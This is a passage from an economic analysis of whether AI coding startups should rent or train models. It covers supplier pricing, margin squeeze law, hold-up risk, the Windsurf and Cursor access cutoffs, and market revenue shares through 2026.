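Startups also benefited little from the fall in prices, because their users wanted the newest models, which providers were improving at coding in particular. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 at double the price of Opus. In *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors*, Palazzolo describes a venture capital fund that gave five employees Claude accounts billed by usage. As the employees moved to more advanced models, each account's cost rose to more than $1,000 a day.

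Rising token use also raises the cost of the providers' own flat-rate plans, so they may start selling their best models only by the token. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* suggests that this could happen to the most advanced models, while a $20 plan with a model as good as Opus 4.8 could soon become profitable. The change would help startups because, although they would pay no less for the best models, their suppliers would stop selling the same models to developers at a large discount.

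### Competition between suppliers

A startup is much less exposed to one supplier's prices if several suppliers want its business. In 2026, OpenAI was cutting its prices to win customers from Anthropic. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would extend an earlier discount only if Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI offered more than 30% off, on a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Parekh, summarising a report in The Information, says the switch took hours of code changes and a few days of work on Replit's products, less time than Replit had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic.

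Companies that use coding models for their own software are switching too. At Rippling, a human resources software company with hundreds of engineers, Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%. By October, Anthropic's share had fallen to 18% and OpenAI's had risen to 52%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Rippling's chief executive, Parker Conrad, said the company was looking to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper.

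In the worked example with 20% heavy users, a 30% discount takes the renting startup from losing $80 per subscriber, on average, to making $4. It still loses $500 on each heavy user, and its margin is still far below the provider's, but it roughly breaks even on tokens without training a model.

Some founders were already getting 20% to 30% off list price before OpenAI's latest offers, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著 多家Anthropic客户编码* (2026). Parekh reports that managers at three software companies said Anthropic ends a discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, while OpenAI allows time to renegotiate. Under Anthropic's terms, a startup that grows faster than it planned pays more for each token beyond that limit.

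Some discounts may even hurt application companies. OpenAI offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off the models it uses to develop its own products, on condition that it used Codex instead of a rival such as Claude Code or OpenCode. If OpenAI attaches that condition widely, the price war will make models cheaper for businesses but steer them away from independent coding tools.

The price war may not last, either. OpenAI has projected computing costs well above its revenue for 2026, so it can't keep cutting prices indefinitely without more money from investors. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that a cheaper model can cost more per finished task if it fails more often, once people's time is included. Suppose an attempt costs $2 in tokens, one in five attempts fails, and each failure wastes $20 of a programmer's time. A finished task then costs $7.50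 on average. With a model that is 30% cheaper but fails three times in ten, a finished task costs about $10.60.

OpenAI also lets its subscribers sign in to certain outside products, including Cognition's Devin, and use their ChatGPT plan's allowance there. The startup pays nothing for those tokens and can charge for the rest of its product. But the customer has to keep a subscription with OpenAI, which sells a competing agent.

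### Margin squeeze in American and European law

If a supplier did squeeze a startup, the startup's legal position would depend heavily on where it brought its case.

The leading American case is *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. Four small internet providers in California bought wholesale broadband access from AT&T and competed with it for customers. They complained that AT&T charged them too much and its own customers too little. The Court ruled against them, holding that a price squeeze is not illegal if the wholesale and retail prices are each lawful. Antitrust law didn't require AT&T to sell to its rivals, so it didn't require a wholesale price that left them a profit. AT&T's low retail price would be illegal only if it was predatory, meaning that it was below cost and AT&T had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later.

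The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in 2011, in a case about TeliaSonera, the former Swedish telephone monopoly. It held that a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be an abuse even if neither price would be unlawful alone and the company had no duty to supply its rivals. The test is whether a competitor as efficient as the dominant company could cover its costs. Courts should normally use the dominant company's own retail costs to decide, which makes this the same comparison of *p* with *w* + *c*. The competitor also has to show that the squeeze could harm competition, and the company can try to justify its prices.

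The two approaches would give different results for the 20% row of the worked example. The provider earns $200 from an average subscriber whose tokens cost it $112 to compute, so on these figures the plan is priced above cost and an American predatory pricing claim would probably fail. But the same tokens cost a startup $280 at list price. The retail price is therefore below the wholesale price before the startup has paid for anything else, which is the clearest kind of squeeze under the European test.

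A European startup would still have to show that its supplier was dominant. Replit's move from Anthropic to OpenAI within days would be good evidence against dominance. A startup would have a stronger case if its customers insisted on one provider's model and left when offered another. The provider could not defend itself merely by arguing that AI is a new, fast-growing market that needs heavy investment, because the court in TeliaSonera held that this doesn't generally matter.

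## How a supplier can withdraw or limit access

Replit could move most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI because switching was easy. A startup that would lose customers or months of work by switching has less protection against its supplier, which could impose worse terms later even if its prices are fair today. Economists call this risk the hold-up problem.

### The hold-up problem

Klein, Crawford and Alchian illustrated the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) with a printer who sets up a press to serve one publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is running, the publisher can demand a price cut of almost $2,000 a day, and the printer will still earn more by accepting than by switching. A contract can rule out some of these demands but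 can't cover every circumstance, and going to court is slow and expensive. A printer who expects such demands may therefore decide not to buy the press.

A coding startup that has built its harness and won its customers around one model is in the printer's position. Suppose it earns *v* a month with that model, would earn *u* a month with the best alternative, and would have to spend *S* to switch. Over *T* months, the provider can extract up to *T*(*v* − *u*) + *S* before the startup would be better off leaving. For example, a startup that earns $1 million a month, and would earn $700,000 with another model after spending $200,000 to switch, could lose up to $3.8 million in a year. Replit's *S* was only a few days of work. But *u* also depends on whether customers will accept the alternative, so quick code changes won't help a startup whose customers insist on Claude.

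Klein and colleagues predicted that companies would tend to own an asset, instead of contracting for its use, when they had a lot of money exposed in this way. Their best-known example is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, in 1926. (Ronald Coase later disputed that hold-up was the reason for that purchase.)

Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) also gives a reason not to own an asset. In their theory, the owner is whoever decides everything the contract leaves open. Ownership gives that party more bargaining power and more reason to invest, but it gives the other party less reason to invest. The owner should therefore be the party whose effort adds the most value and is hardest to specify in a contract.

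For a general-purpose model, most of the value comes from the provider's research and computing, so the theory favours renting. If the value comes mainly from the startup's own tasks, tools and feedback, the theory favours owning, although this supports adapting an open-weight model more than training one from scratch. The theory fits models imperfectly because only one party can control a printing press, while a provider and a startup can each hold a copy of the same weights.

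A provider also has a reputation to protect. If it takes advantage of one startup, others may move to its rivals before the same thing happens to them.

### Anthropic and Windsurf in 2025

In spring 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May, it didn't give Windsurf direct access, so Windsurf's users could reach the model only with their own API keys. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was also cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity.

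Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers it expected to keep.

Windsurf still had some Claude capacity through other hosting companies, but not enough. It removed Claude from its free plan, except for users with their own API keys, and warned paying users that they might have trouble accessing it. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch.

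OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. According to press reports, the main obstacle was that Microsoft, under its agreement with OpenAI, would have had a claim to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Mohan and some of the research staff and licensed Windsurf's technology, for about $2.4 billion in total, and Cognition bought the rest of the company three days later. The cutoff therefore doesn't seem to have caused the break-up. Cognition said at the time of its purchase that Windsurf had $82 million in annualized revenue and that its enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter. Windsurf was still a substantial business after more than a month without most of its direct access to Claude, although not many annual contracts would have come up for renewal in that time.

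### OpenAI and Cursor in 2026

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract had a change-of-control clause, which gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks. Until the shutoff, Cursor could keep using the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

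OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms too. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. Musk's admission concerned distillation, which is training one model on another's output. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. But Cursor could have generated a large amount of Astra output on real programming tasks, and its new owner was training a competing model.

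IDC also thought the withdrawal would help OpenAI's own agent, Codex, by removing a leading alternative for developers who wanted OpenAI's models. Codex would have benefited whatever OpenAI's motive was, so the benefit isn't much evidence that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext.

Musk responded that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell was more conciliatory and said Cursor was talking to OpenAI. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* quotes a post in which Truell wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business".

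Truell also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The cutoff could affect a larger share of customers, since a quarter of them could each send a fifth of their requests to OpenAI's models and still account for only 5% of traffic. Some people on X found the traffic figure hard to believe.

Cursor was better able to cope with losing a supplier than it would have been a few months earlier. It had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July, so The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) called OpenAI's leverage "thinner than it looks". Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

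November 12 seems to have passed without a shutoff. On November 23, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* still listed OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.6, but none from the GPT-6 family. A price list can be out of date, but this one is consistent with later reporting. On December 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI had reached a new deal with SpaceX and would keep its models in Cursor, now called Grok Build. So Cursor's customers probably never lost the older models, but they went without GPT-6 Astra for weeks after OpenAI's own subscribers had it.

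The Cursor dispute is closer to the economic theory of hold-up than the Windsurf one. In that theory, a supplier threatens to leave to get better terms, then continues trading. OpenAI threatened to leave Cursor and ended up with a new contract, while Anthropic gave up Windsurf's business.

### What set off the cutoffs

Both disputes began with a sale, or reports of one, to a company that competed with the supplier. The suppliers' responses changed with the buyer:

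| Change of ownership | Supplier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reportedly agrees to buy Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | Cut off most direct access |
| Cognition buys Windsurf instead, 2025 | Anthropic | Restored access |
| SpaceX buys Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI | Gave notice and withheld new models, then made a new deal |
| SpaceX buys Cursor, 2026 | Anthropic | Promised more computing power |

Anthropic restored Windsurf's access when Cognition bought it, even though Cognition sells a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. This suggests that Anthropic objected to OpenAI in particular, not to a rival coding product. Its support for Cursor suggests that a startup can keep its access even after a rival model company buys it. IDC thinks Anthropic may have treated Cursor differently because Anthropic gets computing power from SpaceX. If so, each company had something the other needed. The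 economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to an exchange of hostages, because each side would suffer if it broke the relationship, but few startups have anything similar to offer a supplier.

We can't infer much from these cases about startups that stay independent. Some have kept very good access. For example, Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent features, offers Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest public models. But a small startup that lost API access would attract much less attention than Windsurf or Cursor did.

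In January 2026, Anthropic blocked OpenCode, an independent open-source coding agent, and similar tools from running on customers' Claude subscriptions. The tools could still use the API, but their users had to start paying by the token, which was more expensive, while Claude Code's users kept the flat rate. OpenAI has allowed some outside products to use its subscriptions, but it could presumably withdraw that permission too.

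A change-of-control clause can cost a startup money even if no supplier ever uses it. Model companies are among the most likely buyers of a coding startup, and they will pay less if the purchase might end the startup's access to one of its best models. The price drops less when the buyer can supply a good model itself, as OpenAI could have done for Windsurf.

### Limits short of a cutoff

A supplier that wants to keep its customer can still limit what it provides. Most simply, providers cap how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute, and a fast-growing startup can reach the cap even if it can pay for more. Founderboat's *We are in a market that's had an iPod moment* (2025), a summary of an interview with Truell, describes the providers as one of Cursor's main bottlenecks. They had to plan their own capacity around Cursor's growth.

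Providers also retire models. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises advance notice and recommends replacements, but warns that software built on its models may need occasional updates. Zed's list of retired models includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lasted only about four months. A startup that uses another company's API may therefore have to switch models even when it was happy with the one it had.

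Access to the strongest models can come with conditions. Anthropic stores the input and output of agents that use Claude Fable 5.1, and says it does this to prevent harm, not to train its models. Companies that use Cursor with privacy mode on must approve this storage before they can use the model. If a request triggers one of Anthropic's security guardrails, a weaker model, Claude Opus, answers it instead. Cursor can't waive either condition. Providers also decide which regions can use a model, and Cursor's *Available models* warns that using your own API key may not get around the restriction.

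A provider may also decide not to sell its best model. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers of Claude Code and Codex wouldn't have those models either, so a startup would not immediately fall behind these products. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's engineers could use the models to build better products, while the startup's engineers could not. Training its own model would help the startup only if that model came close to the withheld ones, which seems unlikely for a company that could not build a frontier model before.

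Contract terms can also make it harder for a startup to stop renting models. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and says that xAI's terms are similar. In 2025, Anthropic's standard commercial terms went further by barring customers from using its services to build a competing product. Read literally, this ban could cover many coding agents, although Anthropic openly sells to companies that make them. Those companies depend on Anthropic continuing to interpret the ban narrowly.

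The ban on training matters most to a startup that rents a model now and hopes to replace it with its own later. Much of its most useful data will be records of the rented model reading files, choosing tools and fixing bugs. It may be able to learn from its users' tasks and from whether they kept the resulting code, but it can't simply train that model to copy the rented model's answers. The startup would have to keep the two kinds of data separate from the start and check what its contracts say about each.

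### Several suppliers, resellers and customers' own keys

A startup can reduce this risk by using more than one supplier. Cursor's price list includes models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, as well as its own. But the protection is limited because many customers want one of a few top models. IDC expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic if OpenAI withdrew. Replacement capacity can also be scarce just when a startup needs it, as Windsurf found.

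A startup can also get a provider's models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. This gives the startup another source of capacity and a contract with a company that may have less reason to cut it off. But the provider still decides which models the cloud company can sell, and can set conditions on their use.

Customers can instead bring their own access. When OpenAI planned to leave Cursor, it told developers on its help page that they could connect Cursor to OpenAI's models with their own API keys or with an account at a service such as Amazon Bedrock. These connections worked only for chat and agent tasks on the developer's own computer, not for code completion, automatic model selection, cloud agents, scheduled automations or Cursor's command-line version.

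The page also suggested installing Codex inside Cursor as an extension, which developers could use with a ChatGPT subscription. They would still work in Cursor's editor, but OpenAI's product would do the agent's work.

Customers' own keys don't always work well, either. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *With custom model api key get request error*, GPT-5.1 Codex failed with these keys because it needed a newer OpenAI API format, and Cursor supported only the older one for customers' keys. Cursor had to do engineering work to support a model it wasn't supplying.

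European law gives a startup little help when a supplier withdraws access. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web notes that these rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service, and that nobody has ruled on whether a model API counts as a cloud service under them. The notice a startup gets therefore depends mostly on its contract, and a small startup will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

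### Routing and what it saves

Routing can make a change of supplier less noticeable. Cursor's router chooses a model for each request, and by default the user can't see which one. Cursor says it hides the choice so that people judge results on merit. Hiding it should also make customers less attached to a particular model, which makes any one supplier easier to replace.

The router still depends on outside models. A company that uses Cursor can block models it doesn't want, but the router stops working if the company blocks Grok 4.6, or both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Cursor could presumably add other models if both suppliers left, but it has to validate a new model for routing first.

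Routing also saves money, though often less than you would expect from the per-token prices. The table applies Cursor's listed prices to the earlier hypothetical 40-call task, in which the agent sends 4.3 million input tokens, all but 205,000 of them cached. It also assumes 50,000 output tokens.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the task |
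|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.84 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.42 |
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $1.05 |

Composer's output costs an eighth as much as Opus's, but a whole task on Composer costs more than a third as much as on Opus, because cached input costs the same on both. Grok 4.7 saves almost nothing on this task despite its much cheaper output. If Cursor's router sent half of these tasks to Composer instead of Opus, the total bill would fall by about 32%. The real saving could be smaller, since a weaker model may need more steps or fail more often.

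Cursor has also moved the cost of outside models onto its customers. Its new plans include only its own models, and customers who want Claude or GPT pay the API list price from the first request. Business customers pay another $0.25 per million tokens on most outside models, even when they use their own API keys. That would add about $1.09 to the Opus task in the table. Cursor therefore no longer loses money when a heavy user chooses an expensive outside model, but customers have less reason to get that model through Cursor.

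### What changes when the model changes

Replacing one model with another can take only a few lines of code, but getting the product to perform as well as before usually takes more work. Popular AI lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows among the things that can tie a developer to one provider, and a startup has its own version of each.

The harness may need new instructions, because wording that works well with one model can make another too cautious or too eager to edit. Its tools may need to change too. OpenAI designed its coding models to edit files by writing a patch, a compact list of changes, while Anthropic's editing tool has Claude give the exact text to replace. A model may make more mistakes with a format that appeared less often in its training.

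Costs can also change in ways the price list doesn't make obvious. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Cursor warns that the same input can use more tokens with Claude Sonnet 5. A startup that changes models may therefore need to adjust its usage limits, its caching and the point at which the harness summarises a long conversation. It also has to retest on real tasks, since a model with a higher benchmark score can still do worse in a harness tuned for another model.

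A startup can do much of this work in advance by keeping a second model running on a small share of its traffic. This takes some engineering time every month, but if the supplier gives a week's notice, the startup can send the second model more requests. Training its own model wouldn't remove this work, because the startup would also have to retune the harness for each new version of that model.

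## Whether model companies take over the revenue of coding products

A startup can pay fair prices, keep its access to models and still lose its business if customers prefer its supplier's own coding agent. People often describe this as model companies "absorbing" the revenue of coding products. The phrase can mean several things, and training its own model helps a startup with some of them more than others.

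### What absorption can mean

Imagine a startup that earns $100 million a year and rents its model from one provider. The provider launches its own agent, and a third of the startup's customers move to it. To show customer loss like this, we would need the startup's cancellation figures and evidence of where the customers went, since some may have moved to another startup or stopped using coding agents.

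Now suppose no customers leave, but the market grows by $900 million and the provider gets $800 million of that. The startup's revenue doubles, but its share of the market falls from 100% to 20%. This is growth capture, and it would show up in each company's share of new spending.

The startup might also keep its customers and its share of growth but pay $80 million of its $100 million in revenue to the provider in API fees. In this case, called pass-through, the provider takes most of the revenue without selling a coding product. Evidence of pass-through would be API fees that make up a large share of revenue.

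Owning a model directly reduces how much of its revenue a startup passes on to model companies. It helps the startup keep customers and capture growth only if it makes the product good enough or cheap enough to change what customers choose.

### Annualized revenue since 2024

Most of the figures below come from Asplund. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* give the same figure for Claude Code. The Replit and Lovable figures come from the companies' announcements. The $24 billion is Menlo Ventures' estimate of business spending in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, and it excludes individual subscribers.

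| Product | Date | Annualized revenue | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | November 2024 | $400 million | Asplund | Recurring revenue |
| Cursor | November 2024 | $65 million | Asplund | Recurring revenue |
| Cursor | April 2025 | $200 million | Asplund | Recurring revenue |
| Cursor | End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Asplund | Run rate |
| Cursor | June 2026 | About $4 billion | Asplund, date corrected | Run rate |
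| Windsurf | July 2025 | $82 million | Asplund | Recurring revenue, just before Cognition bought it |
| Cognition | April 2026 | $492 million | Asplund | Recurring revenue, presumably including Windsurf |
| Replit | September 2025 | $150 million | Replit | Run rate |
| Lovable | July 2025 | $100 million | Lovable | Recurring revenue |
| Lovable | November 2025 | $200 million | Lovable | Recurring revenue |
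| Codex | January 2026 | $1 billion | Asplund | Run rate |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Asplund | Run rate |
| Claude Code and Codex together | September 2026 | $24 billion | Menlo Ventures | Estimated spending by businesses |

Asplund writes that Cursor had "$4B annualized revenue in 2025, up from $1.2B at the end of 2025", but the first date must be wrong. He also describes the $60 billion purchase price as 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue, which implies that revenue was $4 billion at the time of the deal in June 2026.

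Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025, less than a year after its launch. Cursor then more than tripled its revenue in about six months, so at least until the sale, it must have been replacing the spending of any customers it lost. It was probably losing some, because Constantin reported in July that price rises were pushing businesses from Cursor to Claude Code.

### Who got the growth

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in a survey published on November 3, 2026 that businesses were spending $34.0 billion a year on AI coding products by September, 7.7 times as much as a year earlier. Claude Code and Codex accounted for 70% of that spending.

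| | 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | About $1 billion | $24.0 billion | About 24 times |
| All other coding products | About $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 2.9 times |
| Total | About $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion | 7.7 times |

On these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI took nearly four-fifths of the growth, but the rest of the market still almost tripled. Menlo also estimates that 55% of new AI spending across all uses came from new budgets rather than existing software or labour budgets. Much of the money that went to Claude Code may therefore never have been available to Cursor.

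The two groups have also become harder to separate. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) lists Cursor, Cognition and Factory, another maker of coding agents, as leaders of the independent group. But Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which trains its own foundation models. Businesses provided 60% of Cursor's revenue in April. If they provided the same share of its $4 billion run rate in June, counting Cursor with the model companies would raise their share from 70% to about 78%.

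The survey has several weaknesses. Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American business decision-makers for the survey between September 8 and 26. The respondents oversee more than $4 billion in AI spending, only about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI. Menlo combined their answers with its own company-by-company estimates, so the $34 billion figure depends heavily on those estimates. 岳 also describes the total as global, although everyone surveyed was American.

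Menlo also seems to have changed its definitions. Its previous report, Menlo Ventures (2025), put 2025 business spending on generative AI at $37 billion, according to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, but the new one puts it at $33 billion. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* reports that the older coding figure was $4 billion, so the change matters less for coding.

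Claude Code also leads by a wide margin in counts of published code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks code changes on public GitHub that it can attribute to a particular agent. Claude Code accounted for 83% of 225.8 million such changes by December 1, up from 77% of 136.1 million in the August edition. If these are running totals, Claude Code produced about nine-tenths of the changes added between the two counts. But Amplifying counts different agents in different units, and it understates Codex's output by counting pull requests, each of which can bundle many changes. The index also excludes private code, which is what most businesses pay to have written.

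*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, reports that GitHub Copilot is still the coding leader among large businesses and that 65% of them prefer to buy from established suppliers when they can. Menlo, by contrast, puts established software companies at only 4% of coding spending, or about $1.4 billion. Both could be right if many companies buy Copilot seats for all their programmers but spend much more on agents for the heaviest users. a16z has invested in both Cursor and OpenAI, so it also has a stake in the outcome.

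We have less evidence on whether businesses are switching or just buying more. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a survey of about 500 businesses by Enterprise Technology Research. The share using Anthropic's models rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, partly because of coding assistants, while OpenAI's fell from a peak of 62% to 56%. Anthropic gained far more than OpenAI lost, so most of its new customers probably added a supplier. But the survey covers all uses of AI and doesn't measure how many coding customers left a startup.

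These surveys also don't measure how much of the $10.1 billion spent on other coding products goes on to Anthropic and OpenAI as API fees. If half of it does, the two companies receive about 85% of business spending on coding products, not 70%. The proportion could be even higher for 2025, since by one estimate Cursor was paying Anthropic more than its entire revenue.

### Why a provider would compete with its customers

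A provider that sells its own agent receives the whole subscription price, while one that supplies a startup receives only the API fees. Programmers are also unusually valuable users. Anthropic's business customers who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month each, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The average Claude Code developer used about $180 of tokens a month at list prices when Opus 4.6 was current. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since subscribers pay less than list price, but they help explain why Anthropic made a product for programmers.

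Selling the product also gives the provider better data. An API supplier sees its model's inputs and outputs, but it may not see whether the programmer kept the code. Sacra's *Model Labs Becoming IDE Competitors* suggests that OpenAI wanted Windsurf partly because a code editor would show it how developers changed the code. OpenAI could also have added the editor to ChatGPT subscriptions.

Control of the customer relationship may matter most. When Cursor made GPT-5 its default model in 2025, it could move users' requests from Anthropic to OpenAI without the users choosing to switch. Anthropic doesn't face that risk with users of its own product, Claude Code.

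The main reason for a model company not to launch a rival coding product is that its API customers may switch to another supplier. Suppose a startup has revenue *R* and pays a fraction *f* of it to its model provider, which then launches a rival product at the same price and wins a fraction *s* of the startup's customers. If the startup keeps using the provider's API, the provider's revenue rises from *fR* to *sR* + (1 − *s*)*fR*. If the startup switches, the provider gets only *sR*, so launching the product raises its revenue only if *s* is greater than *f*. In that case, a provider that receives 70% of the startup's revenue in fees would have to win more than 70% of the startup's customers.

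So a startup's threat to leave is strongest when it pays most of its revenue to the model provider, which is also when its finances are weakest. The threat weakens as the market grows, because the provider can also win customers who never used the startup. Menlo's figures suggest that this effect was very large. If every other coding company had stopped buying from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two would have lost at most about $10 billion in annual fees from business sales, compared with the $24 billion that Claude Code and Codex bring in. This estimate assumes that the other companies don't pay more in fees than they earn.

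### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, shortly before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Parekh credits this growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

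In the filing, Anthropic describes Claude Code as planning, writing, testing, debugging and committing code, which is close to how Cognition describes Devin. Anthropic also sells a set of tools for building agents, the Claude Platform, and tells investors that these are "the same ones we use to build our own applications." This suggests that Anthropic isn't keeping better tools for itself, but it also means that a startup using the platform has the same tools as its competitor and has to stand out in some other way.

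Anthropic depended on a few large customers in 2025. According to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), two customers that Anthropic doesn't name each accounted for 12% of its revenue. That comes to about $550 million each. Cursor could well be one of them, since Foundamental estimated that it paid Anthropic about $650 million a year.

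In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and the top five together made up about 25%. Revenue for the period was about $33 billion, including $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The top five therefore paid about $8 billion, which is more than the whole independent coding market is likely to have earned from businesses in that time, so some of the five are probably not coding startups. A coding startup that threatens to leave Anthropic now has less influence than Cursor had in 2025.

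Anthropic still has a strong reason to keep its API customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that the company has promised to spend almost $650 billion on computing, often with minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. If demand falls short, Anthropic would be better off selling computing capacity to a competitor than leaving it idle. Anthropic is also used to selling through its rivals. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing products.

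### Teece's theory and the scarce asset

The economist David Teece asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why companies that invent a product often lose the profits to others. One of his examples was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced to the United States in 1973. EMI had an excellent product, but hospitals also needed training, support and servicing, which competitors such as General Electric were much better at providing. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

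Teece argued that an inventor keeps the profits if its product is hard to copy. If copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to make and sell the product. A company can safely rent an asset that many suppliers offer, but the only supplier of an essential asset can demand a large share of the profits.

Cursor and GitHub Copilot popularised AI coding products before Claude Code existed, so they are in EMI's position. Their products were fairly easy to copy, judging by how quickly Claude Code overtook Cursor. Who keeps the revenue therefore depends on which of the complementary assets is scarce.

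Adequate models are cheap. Menlo estimates that open-weight models handled 19% of American businesses' tokens in September 2026 but received only 4% of their spending on models. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for private models, and their price had fallen by about two-thirds in a year, according to 岳.

Fewer companies offer the best models. Anthropic has 55% of business spending on model APIs and OpenAI has 31%. A startup that leaves one of them but still wants a top model will probably go to the other, and both sell coding agents. But no company's lead is secure. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and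 the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

PitchBook argues that integration with customers' systems is the lasting asset. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but says Claude Code has become part of customers' software testing and compliance systems, which are hard to change. If so, a startup could benefit from integration too. But Rippling's engineers moved most of their work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' within five months, so integration can't have been much of an obstacle for them.

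This leaves the ability to keep producing top models, which takes computing power, researchers and a lot of money. Anthropic's computing commitments give some idea of the scale, and even Cursor sold itself to get enough computing power.

A model is both essential and scarce, but Teece advised owning such an asset only if the company could afford it and competitors weren't already better placed. Otherwise, the company should get access by contract. Few coding startups meet either condition for a model that competes with the best, so Teece's advice to most of them would be to rent one or find a partner. They may meet both conditions for a smaller model that does routine work.

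### Replit

Replit's history suggests that model companies don't always take over the revenue of the companies that rent their models, since Replit should have been among the first to lose its revenue. It began in 2016 as a website where people could write and run programs without installing anything. In 2023 it trained a small code-completion model and released it with open weights. By June 2025, Reuters reported, it had dropped its plans to train its own models.

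By then Replit had a product that worked well with other companies' models. It launched its app builder, Replit Agent, in September 2024, using Anthropic's models. A year later it announced that its annualized revenue had risen from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. A small completion model couldn't have done the agent's work, so it's hard to see how continuing to train such models would have produced the same growth.

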